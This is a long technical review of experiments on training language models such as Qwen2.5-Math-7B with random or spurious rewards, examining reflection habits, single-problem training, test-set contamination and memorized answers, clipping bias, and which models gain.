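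When Kou and colleagues trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with correct rewards, its score rose from 16.9% to 76.0%, and the final model didn't write "wait" once in their sample. Related expressions such as "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace it. The low starting score is probably due to the prompt, as it was in other studies of this model. Even so, the model can gain more than it did from random rewards without learning to write "wait". It may still reflect in other words, such as the "recheck" that Liu and colleagues found in its model family.

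Reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen a model's existing reflective habit. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They then trained it for 400 steps with GRPO and correct rewards. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" disappeared from a sample of three million tokens. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had been too long to finish, so training might have removed the word just by shortening them. But the word also almost disappeared when the researchers raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens.

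The training procedure also matters. The Allen Institute's own reinforcement learning raised OLMo 3's self-reflection rate from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, while a 400-step run of Kou and colleagues' procedure on the same base model slightly lowered it. Repeating the experiment on the fine-tuned model with rewards set by coin toss would test whether clipping favors whatever is common. If it does, "wait" should remain, even though correct rewards removed it.

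### Are reflective responses more accurate?

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) cites several studies in which reflection is associated with more accurate reasoning but longer responses. Comparing the accuracy of responses with and without reflection can overstate or understate the benefit of reflection, because a model may reflect more on some problems than on others. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step as reflective only if it refers to the model's own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it. In reasoning models, often a third or more of the steps met this definition, but their frequency did not vary reliably with problem difficulty.

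Liu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing responses to the same problem. They took the problems on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 new responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This suggests that reflection gives at most a modest advantage, though the comparison could understate its value if the model mainly reflects after making a mistake. The comparison also used a model already trained on correct rewards. The relevant figure for random rewards is the accuracy of reflective responses before training, which Liu and colleagues didn't report.

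Reflection helps only if the model is good at checking. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) shows this with very small models, where the researchers could set the error rate of the checks. GRPO raised the share of steps with reflection to 60% when the checks rarely rejected correct steps, and lowered it to almost zero when they rejected many. GRPO could adjust this way because its rewards, unlike random ones, depended on the outcome.

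### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues found that training with correct feedback on a single problem greatly improved a model's mathematics score and changed its self-reflection. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on one problem, copied 128 times to fill a batch, with eight rollouts for each copy. With the best problem, the score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Most of the other problems they tried individually gave gains of about 30 percentage points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

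The problem they studied most closely asks about wind pressure on a sail, and Gao and colleagues later used the same problem to minimize entropy. The pressure is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the correct answer is $\sqrt[3]{2048}$, or about 12.70. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The untrained model already found most of the steps and answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its responses, but 12.8 in only 6.3%.

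A reward for the answer to one problem is a weak signal, but it is still informative because it depends on what the response says, and a model has to do nearly all of the reasoning correctly to earn it. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the answer that earned the reward. The table gives the best MATH-500 score from each run.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 (%) |
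|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| Reward for 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Reward for 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| Reward for a huge number that the model never gives | 64.4 |
| No reward, only a term that raises entropy | 63.4 |

Rewarding 4 instead of 12.8 lowered the score by almost 18 points, so the content of the reward matters a lot here, unlike with random rewards. The last two rows are similar because a reward that the model never receives leaves every advantage at zero, so only the other terms of the loss can change the model. One of these terms encourages higher entropy and by itself produced a gain of 27.4 points in 20 steps.

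That gain complicates the explanation based on falling entropy. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising entropy for four steps added 6.2 points, while Gao and colleagues reported that lowering it for ten steps added 25.8. If raising and lowering entropy both help at first, part of the early improvement probably comes from something else, such as more readable answers. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute much of the gain from some problems to better formatting, although they find that the sail problem adds more than formatting alone does.

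The low starting score also inflates these gains. Liu and colleagues measured 61.8% for the same untrained model when they gave it only the question. From that starting score, the best single problem would give a gain of 11.8 points. Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the gains a little more. Wang and colleagues report a best score of 39.8% even for a run with every part of the loss switched off, which can't change the model.

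### When did reflection words increase?

The untrained model already used "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" in some responses. In the one-problem runs, the number of responses containing these words rose, mainly after about 1,250 steps. In the run on 1,209 problems, it fell slightly. Both kinds of training reached the same score, so the increase wasn't necessary for the gain.

The timing of the extra reflection supports the same conclusion for the sail problem, because most of the improvement came long before it. The model was already solving that problem almost every time before step 100, and its average score on six tests rose by only 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. The evidence is less clear for the best-scoring problem, from geometry, where 9.9 points of the 18.1-point average gain came after step 500.

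Responses to the training problem became longer at about the same time as reflection words became more common. If test responses also became longer, more of them would contain one of the three words even if the model reflected no more often per sentence. Later, the model's responses to the sail problem mixed correct steps with meaningless text in several languages, though its responses to test problems remained readable. *SRPO* (2025) reports a steadier rise in reflection and backtracking during larger-scale training, again with informative rewards.

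### Less repetition

Besides code reasoning, Shao and colleagues name the habit of writing a response without getting stuck in repetition. Before training, Wang and colleagues' model responded to one cubic equation by copying the question and writing "Highlight" over and over, without giving an answer. A model that stops doing this will answer more questions, which could raise its score even if its mathematics stays the same.

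In their slides, Shao and colleagues list a reward for avoiding repetition as a counterpart to the Python reward. They write that such habits are easy to bring out and often go with better performance. But like the Python reward, this one can show only whether the habit helps a model, not whether random rewards strengthen the habit.

Clipping may not reduce repetition. Once a model has written the same word several times, that word is usually the most likely continuation, so an update that favors likely tokens would make the loop harder to leave. Such an update could reduce repetition only by making the model less likely to start a loop. Measuring how often loops begin and how long they last, before and after random-reward training, would separate these two effects.

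### What a habit needs

Random rewards can raise a score by strengthening a habit only if the habit is already common. Training acts only on responses the model writes, and a habit that appears in one response out of 10,000 would turn up about once in ten batches of the size Shao and colleagues used. Clipping also tends to favor the option that already has the higher probability, so a rare habit would be more likely to shrink than grow.

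The update must also favor the habit, and it may not do so even if the habit is common across whole responses. Clipping acts on individual tokens, so its effect depends on how likely the model is to start the habit at the point where it could do something else instead.

Finally, responses with the habit must be right more often than other responses to the same problems. If training raises the habit's share of responses from $f_0$ to $f_1$ without changing the accuracy of either kind of response, the score changes by

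$$(f_1 - f_0)\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

where $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the two accuracies. If reflection rose from 10% to 30% of responses and made them five points more accurate, the score would rise by one point. To account for the whole gain of 21.4 points, even a habit that went from absent to universal would need an accuracy advantage of 21.4 points. Reflection had no such consistent advantage in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B its best-known form, "wait", was too rare to strengthen.

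## Are the gains recalled test answers?

The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a very large amount of web text. That text may have included the test problems and their answers, which researchers call contamination. If so, random rewards could raise the model's score by making it recall those answers more often, without making it better at new problems.

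In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that contamination is the main cause of the gains. (*Mirage or Method?* is by a different group whose first author is also called Wu.) The alternative they consider is that Qwen2.5-Math is so good at mathematics that even noisy updates help it. If so, random rewards should also work on problems the model can't have seen.

### Completing a problem from its opening words

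To look for contamination, Wu and colleagues cut off each test problem partway and had the model continue the text, always picking the most probable token. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing words exactly, and how often the model then gave the right answer. In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find how many integers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given the first 40% of the wording, which doesn't mention 2²⁴, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued the same opening with a question about divisors.

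The table gives the results for six test sets. LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) contains new problems, and MinervaMath contains university-level problems.

| Test set (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completions from 60% of the text (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: exact completions from 60% (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answers from the full text (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answers from 40% (%) |
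|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6 | 3.8 | 72.2 | 41.2 |
| AMC (83) | 42.2 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath (272) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 2.6 |
| LiveMathBench (100) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four AIME 2024 problems correctly whether it saw the full problem text or only 40% of it. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, it answered five correctly from the full text and none from 40%. Newer Qwen models can also complete old problems. For example, Qwen3-14B-Base, given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, completed 43.6% of the problems exactly.

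A model could hardly guess the exact wording of so many questions, so the problems were almost certainly in its training data. Chen and colleagues point out that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination in its technical report, because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar. They believe that DeepScaleR, the dataset used for training on random rewards, is clean, because Alibaba doesn't list the dataset's sources among the model's training data. But DeepScaleR includes AMC and AIME problems, and the table shows that the model recalls problems from both competitions.

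A model that has reconstructed a question from memory can still solve it without remembering the answer. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. It would have gotten about 39% right if it had solved only the problems it completed exactly, at its usual accuracy of 72.2%. Some of the difference may come from remembered answers. But a problem completed with a word or two changed can also be solvable, and the problems the model has memorized may be easier than average.

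Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2.4% of the shortened problems correctly, but it is a poor control because it answered only 1.6% of the complete ones in the same setup. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better control, with 43.6% correct from the full text and 15.0% from 60% of it. Either a model can work out some answers without the whole question, or Llama has memorized some of them too.

Alibaba's chat template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the shortened problems from 53.6% to 20.2%, probably partly because it marks the question as finished, so the model can't simply continue it. But the template may also make recall harder. If it does, random rewards could have raised the score by restoring recall, since Shao and colleagues measured their gains with Alibaba's default prompt. The template's 33-point drop is larger than the 21.4-point gain, so recall could in principle account for the whole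 gain.

Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment and found that training largely brought the model to the score it already had without a template. They interpret this as recall. However, the score would have risen in the same way if training had only repaired the damage done by an unsuitable prompt, whether the model then remembered its answers or worked them out.

### New arithmetic problems

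To test the model on problems it had never seen, Wu and colleagues built a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts with integers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To make a problem with $i$ steps, it takes two shorter expressions that have $i-1$ steps between them and joins them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, chosen at random. The full set has 1,000 problems of each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

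$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left( \frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3 \right) + 81^2$$

The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model would almost never match so many digits, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would give it almost nothing to learn from. The researchers used a graded reward instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\, \min(|a-b|,\, 1) - 0.5\, \min\left( \frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\delta},\, 1 \right)$$

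Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the right answer, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of 0.9998, 8500 gets about 0.495, and 0 gets none.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each length for testing. With correct rewards, the test score rose steadily until it passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With coin-toss rewards, training was unstable, and the gains were small and unreliable on five-step problems and faded on ten-step ones. With inverted rewards (one minus the correct reward), performance quickly collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not benefit from random rewards, and even correct rewards did not lift it above its best of 16 attempts.

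Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains disappear on problems that were not leaked, which would rule out mathematical strength as the cause. But RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Its long calculations with many decimals are hard for this model, and making the model's likely responses more likely helps only if those responses are good.

Their own measurements suggest that this difference matters. For 100 problems from each set, they looked at the probabilities the model gave to the digits in its answers. These were consistently high on MATH-500 but varied much more on ten-step arithmetic, where a typical value was 0.5. They argue that clipping strengthens a token with a probability of 0.85 but has almost no effect on one at 0.5. This explanation depends on the model's confidence, and a model can be confident because it remembers an answer or because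 the problem is easy. A fairer test would use new problems on which the model is as confident and accurate as on MATH-500. Leaked answers can't explain every gain, since Mao and colleagues saw large gains on freshly generated arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training, using ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. After training on random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic. They see the higher score as further evidence of recall. But responses to competition problems may be more alike regardless of recall, because one early mistake in a long calculation changes every later number. Comparing pairs of responses sampled from the model before this training would show how much overlap to expect anyway.

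### Tracing recall through the layers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each token's internal representation passes through the model's 28 layers in order. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which researchers often regard as the model's store of facts.

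Most of this evidence does not come from training on random rewards. The researchers measured perplexity on checkpoints trained with rewards for wrong answers, and for the tests on individual layers they say only that the model was trained on spurious rewards. Unlike random rewards, rewards for wrong answers can push a model in a consistent direction even without clipping, so training on random rewards might not produce the same changes.

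Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell during 150 steps of training, while the perplexity of the full text rose. Yan and colleagues call this divergence the "Perplexity Paradox" and suggest that the model was forming a shortcut from the problem to a memorized answer while getting worse at modeling the problem text. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

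The rise is weak evidence of such a shortcut, because it happened in all the models and this kind of training doesn't involve predicting the problem. The fall in answer perplexity is more informative, but it could mean that the model had become more likely to state any answer, right or wrong. If the perplexity of plausible wrong answers had fallen just as much, recall would be an unlikely explanation.

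Yan and colleagues then used several methods to identify the layers involved. They compared problems the model solved only after training with problems it solved both before and after.

| Method | How it works | Result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Copy one layer's internal values from the trained model into the untrained one and count the right answers this restores | Feed-forward parts restore more answers than attention; the effect is high up to layer 20 and drops sharply at layer 21 |
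| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Overwrite part of a feed-forward layer and measure how much the output probabilities change | Two of the three parts matter most at layers 21–22 |
| Logit lens | Convert the internal state at a given layer directly into token probabilities | In one example, an early signal appears at layer 19 and the answer at layer 23 |
| Neural differential equation | Fit a continuous curve to the changes in the internal state from layer to layer | The two groups of problems move apart most strongly at layers 18–20 |
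| Linear probe | Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the internal state | The classifier works best at layer 20 |

Yan and colleagues infer from these results that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to this signal. They found no such pattern in Llama or OLMo models. Qwen3-8B completed shortened problems, but path patching did not reveal the same role for its middle layers.

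The researchers tested the idea by undoing the training in selected layers. On a set of newly solved MATH-500 problems, the model scored 78% before training and 98% after. Restoring the old feed-forward weights in layers 18–20 lowered the trained model's score to 86%, while restoring those in layers 21–22 instead lowered it to 92%. Layers 18–20 were therefore responsible for up to 12 of the 20 points gained. Restoring the old weights hardly affected the score on problems that the model had solved all along.

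The same experiment on MinervaMath shows that these layers can't produce the gain by themselves. Training raised the score on newly solved problems from 50% to 88%. With training kept only in layers 18–22, the score was 46%, slightly below the untrained model's.

Another problem is that Yan and colleagues treat newly solved problems as leaked, so a real improvement in reasoning would count as leakage too. They chose MinervaMath because its score changed so much, and they treat it as contaminated, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of its problems in the test by Wu and colleagues. If layers 18–20 matter just as much for problems the model has not memorized, they may have a more general role in producing answers. However, undoing the training in these layers made no difference on newly solved problems from LiveMathBench, which supports the recall account.

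A more selective test gives a rough idea of how many gains depend on these layers. Yan and colleagues used a classifier to flag problems that looked leaked, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 for those problems only. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. With the intervention, the model got 19 of the 128 wrong again. Halving the neurons' activity may not block recall completely, so more than 19 answers could depend on recall, but the test gives no direct evidence of it for the other 109.

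Yan and colleagues accept that recall is not the only cause. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers suggest that it had learned to format its answers better or make fuller use of skills it already had. If so, the same changes probably contributed to its gain on MATH-500.

### Random rewards as a check for leaked problems

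If random rewards bring out memorized answers, developers could use them to check whether a model has seen a test. The Allen Institute did this for its OLMo 3 models (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Its researchers removed overlaps between the training data and the tests, then trained the base model with random rewards of 0 or 1. They expected scores to rise if many test problems remained in the training data. Scores on all the benchmarks stayed flat or fell, which they interpret as evidence that the removal had worked.

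This reasoning assumes that a contaminated model would have improved, which is not always true. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, once with 100 mathematics problems from DeepScaleR and once with 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. According to Mao and colleagues, the model improved with the mathematics problems, but with WildChat it hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. Both runs started from the same model with the same contamination, so a model that doesn't improve may still be contaminated.

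A gain also does not show that a model is contaminated, since Mao and colleagues found gains on fresh arithmetic, including some in OLMo 3 checkpoints. Results vary so much between runs that a single run would be poor evidence for or against contamination.

Researchers could test the check on problems that a model is known to have seen. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) notes that the instruct versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 were trained on the training problems of MATH. This is not leakage, because MATH-500 comes from the separate test problems. Researchers could train one of these models on random rewards and then score it on those training problems. If the score didn't rise, the check would be unable to detect memorized problems in that model, and the flat scores in *Olmo 3* would mean much less.

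### What contamination can't explain

Contamination explains several patterns in the results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the text of many MATH-500 problems and gains a lot from random rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B can complete few and Llama models generally gain little or nothing. Random rewards also helped less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. When given 60% of a problem's text, the Qwen model could complete some of the 2024 problems exactly but none of the 2025 ones.

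The recall account is also compatible with the model writing code more often. Wu and colleagues found that some correct responses to shortened problems contained Python code that the model had not run. They suspect that the training data included test problems with worked solutions. A model that recalls such a solution may also reproduce its code, so code use and recall could rise together. But recall can't explain every response, because the model got the published base-six problem wrong and answered versions with new numbers correctly.

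Contamination can explain why the model's likely responses are often right, but not why training on random rewards would make them more likely. Without clipping, the expected update is zero, whether the response is a remembered answer or a mistake.

Wu and colleagues fill this gap with clipping bias, using the same example as Shao and colleagues of a token with probability 0.85. The two groups therefore agree on how random rewards change the model but disagree about what that change brings out. Evidence against clipping bias as the explanation counts against both accounts. If unclipped runs do improve on average, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, the recall account needs another mechanism.

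Yan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training increases recall. They gave the model shortened problems before and after training on spurious rewards. After training, it completed more of the text and gave more right answers on the newly solved MATH-500 problems, but showed no clear change on LiveMathBench. The rise in right answers is partly a selection effect, because the researchers chose problems that the model got right only after training. It is less clear that this selection explains the better completions. Running the test on all 500 problems, after several training runs with coin-toss rewards, would remove the selection effect and show whether random rewards also increase recall.

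## Which models gain, and what predicts it?

Random rewards have also raised scores on newly written problems, so recalled test answers can't fully explain why some models gain and others don't. Researchers have proposed three other predictors: how familiar a model is with the task, how often its answers are already right, and how far along it is in pretraining.

### Familiar tasks

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help when a model already has the ability the task needs, whatever its family. They use pass@k to judge whether a model has that ability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DeepScaleR for the mathematics tests and on puzzles generated by SynLogic for the logic tests. Five of the logic tests come from KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles with newly invented rules. Llama improved without writing code on the puzzles in KOR-Bench's Operation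 category, which involve new mathematical operations.

The table gives scores before training, in percent, and the change after training on random rewards, in points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Change | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | +6.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | +16.7 | 32.5 | −5.7 |
| AMC | 31.0 | +14.7 | 20.2 | +1.1 |
| KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | +26.4 | 60.4 | +8.8 |
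| KOR-Bench Counterfactual | 17.2 | +13.6 | 86.4 | +0.8 |
| KOR-Bench Puzzle | 0.8 | +0.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | −1.2 | 28.8 | −5.2 |
| KOR-Bench Cipher | 4.8 | −1.2 | 8.4 | −4.0 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | +8.7 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 45.2 | −12.5 | 38.6 | −6.5 |
| BBEH (a harder version of BBH) | 1.2 | −1.2 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

Wu and colleagues classify Qwen as strong in mathematics and both models as strong in Operation and Counterfactual. All seven scores in these strong areas rose. Of the other 15 scores, three rose, ten fell and two stayed the same. Neither model could complete any Operation or Counterfactual question word for word when given part of it, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gains in those two areas.

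The 22 scores seem to come from only four training runs, one in mathematics and one in logic for each model, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. The line between strong and weak is also unclear. Qwen lost 12.5 points on BBH, from a starting score of 45.2%, and gained 13.6 on Counterfactual, from 17.2%. It also gained 8.7 points on SynLogic, which the researchers class as weak.

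### Would the most common answer have been better?

A high pass@k shows that a model can find the right answer, but not that the right answer is its most common one. A model that is right in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts. But if it gives the same wrong answer in 30% of its attempts, sharpening would still make it worse.

For sharpening, a better predictor is how often the model's most common answer is right. Wu and colleagues report this rate for three of the tests, from a separate experiment. The table compares it with the score for a single attempt and the score after training on random rewards, all in percent.

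| Model and test | One attempt | Most common of 16 answers | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 46.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 73.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Always giving their most common answer would have raised Llama's and Qwen's MATH-500 scores by about the same amount, almost 14 points. But random rewards raised Qwen's score and lowered Llama's. Llama could have gained from concentrating on its common answers, since its score rose to 41.2% in 30 steps when it was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer to each test question. Random rewards evidently didn't concentrate its answers in this way. Sharpening alone can't explain Qwen's gains, because on all three tests Qwen scored higher than its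 most common answers would have.

Clipping bias is also a doubtful explanation for these runs. They made two updates per batch, so clipping could affect only the second. They also used an upper clipping limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2, which rare tokens reach less often, and kept the lower limit at 0.8. Under the earlier assumption that changes in log-probability are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, this reduces the total probability above the upper limit from 4.3 times the total below the lower limit to 0.9 times. Clipping would then have little tendency to favor likely tokens, yet Qwen gained 26 points on Operation.

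### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Their reward-misalignment model considers a group of $G$ rollouts, of which $n$ are correct. It adds up the advantages of the correct rollouts, before division by the standard deviation. A correct checker gives each of them a reward of 1, and the group's mean reward is $n/G$, so the total is

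$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

Chen and colleagues define the damage as this total minus the total from the coin tosses. They prove that the expected damage is also $n(G-n)/G$ and that its variance is a quarter of that. The table shows the results for a group of 16.

| Correct rollouts | Total with a correct checker | Expected damage | Expected total with a coin | Standard deviation |
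|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

The expected damage is smaller with 14 correct rollouts than with eight, but only because a correct checker would have given the 14 a smaller total advantage. When a coin flip decides the rewards, the correct rollouts get a total advantage of zero on average in every row. The damage model therefore measures how much useful signal is lost, but doesn't explain why a score would rise. It also predicts the same damage for a language model with two correct rollouts as for one with 14.

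To separate strong models from weak ones, Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error: rewarding a wrong response and failing to reward a right one. They prove that, when most rollouts are correct, less of the damage comes from groups in which rewarded wrong responses outnumber unrewarded right ones. But rearranging the formula for the damage shows that, in a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ correct, each rewarded wrong response adds $n/G$ and each unrewarded right one adds $(G-n)/G$. If 14 of 16 rollouts are correct, a coin-flip reward will on average reward one wrong response, which adds 0.875, and miss seven right ones, which add 0.125 each, or 0.875 in total. The two kinds of error do equal damage on average for every value of $n$. The theorem is true because there are more chances to miss a right response when a group has many of them, and this doesn't make the model more likely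 to improve.

The variance of the random total is more useful because it is highest when half the rollouts are correct, which fits Chen and colleagues' observation that scores fluctuated more in models that started near 50% than in models near 70%. But if every problem had the same accuracy, the standard deviation at 70% would be only 8% lower than at 50%, so the formula matches the direction of the difference but probably not its size.

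### A distilled Llama and a small Qwen

Chen and colleagues tested their prediction on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which starts well above an ordinary Llama model on MATH-500, and on the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With clipping, the distilled Llama improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had, but the small Qwen model improved less. Their chart shows the average improvement over six runs per model, but the runs for the 7B model were unclipped and those for the other two were clipped.

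The distilled model's gain shows that random rewards can help a Llama model in mathematics once it has had suitable further training. It doesn't show that accuracy made the difference. The model had learned to write long solutions, and Chen and colleagues limited each response to 8,192 tokens. If some responses reached that limit, training that happened to shorten them would have raised the score.

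The paper also treats these runs as evidence against contamination as the cause. The small Qwen model may be contaminated and still failed to improve, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough. The distilled Llama model's improvement is harder to interpret, because the paper says in one place that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, and in another that nobody has reported contamination in the Llama family.

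A high starting score doesn't guarantee a gain, either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is stronger than its base version, but it hardly improved in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

### The same responses and rewards for two checkpoints

Mao and colleagues tested whether the number of correct rollouts decides the outcome. If it does, two models trained on the same rollouts with the same coin tosses should change in the same way. They used two checkpoints of OLMo 2, which are copies saved during training. One is from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other is from five billion tokens into mid-training.

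Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, 16 times each, for 500 updates. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Within each repetition, both checkpoints got the same responses, coin-toss rewards and starting values for the matrices. The loss had no clipping.

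| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Score before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Second scorer, before (%) | Second scorer, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 41.5 | 28.8 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 38.4 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 41.5 | 21.2 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 39.3 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set of responses. Since both models trained on the same rewarded mistakes and unrewarded right answers, the difference must come from the models themselves. Mao and colleagues point out that the theorem of Chen and colleagues is about models that train on their own new responses, so this result doesn't contradict it.

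The significance tests support a weaker claim than the averages suggest. Of the six tests that Mao and colleagues planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, with the pretraining checkpoint's responses, the mid-training checkpoint changed by an average of 13.6 points, up or down, compared with 1.8.

The second scorer, which discards everything after the model begins a new question, changes the comparison even more. These models often answer a question, then invent another and start answering it, so the main scorer can pick up a number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues used the second scorer, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, far ahead of the mid-training checkpoint, and random rewards lowered its score. The mid-training checkpoint still improved a lot, but it ended below where the pretraining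 checkpoint had started. Random rewards may therefore have restored an ability that the first part of mid-training had hidden. Mao and colleagues have not validated the second scorer, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### How can pushes that cancel raise the average?

The last row of the table matters to the dispute over clipping because its runs had no clipping and used each response for only one update, so the pushes averaged zero. Yet 13 of the 16 runs ended higher than they began, two ended lower and one didn't change. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, although this calculation was made after seeing the results.

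Mao and colleagues show how pushes without an average direction can still change average performance. If $f$ is a smooth measure of performance, $\eta$ the step size, $\hat g$ the random gradient and $C$ its covariance matrix, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big( f(\theta + \eta \hat g) - f(\theta) \big) \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2} \operatorname{tr}\big( \nabla^2 f(\theta)\, C \big)$$

As with entropy, performance rises on average where it curves upwards in the directions of the pushes and falls where it curves downwards. The formula is only a guide because a test score isn't smooth.

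A low starting score creates a similar imbalance, because a model at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. In the 16 runs, the largest loss was 3 points and the largest gain was 43.5. Random changes could therefore raise the average score of a model that scores far below its ability, and lower the average score of one that already scores close to its ability.

### Prompts without a problem

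The training prompts matter too. Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from the end of OLMo 2's mid-training on prompts in which random tokens replaced the math problem. One version kept the instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, as well as the question and answer labels, while the other contained only random tokens. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on both versions, and tested all the models on real arithmetic problems.

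| Model | Training prompts | Score before (%) | Mean after (%) | Range after (%) | Runs that changed by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | real problems | 20.5 | 14.0 | 0–78.0 | 21 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | instruction and random tokens | 20.5 | 17.5 | 0–68.5 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | random tokens only | 20.5 | 20.4 | 14.5–23.0 | 0 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | instruction and random tokens | 44 | 50.8 | 0–91.5 | 7 of 8 |
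| Qwen2.5-7B | random tokens only | 44 | 46.4 | 43.0–51.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction and random tokens | 25.5 | 16.6 | 1.0–64.0 | 6 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random tokens only | 25.5 | 19.6 | 9.0–31.5 | 2 of 8 |

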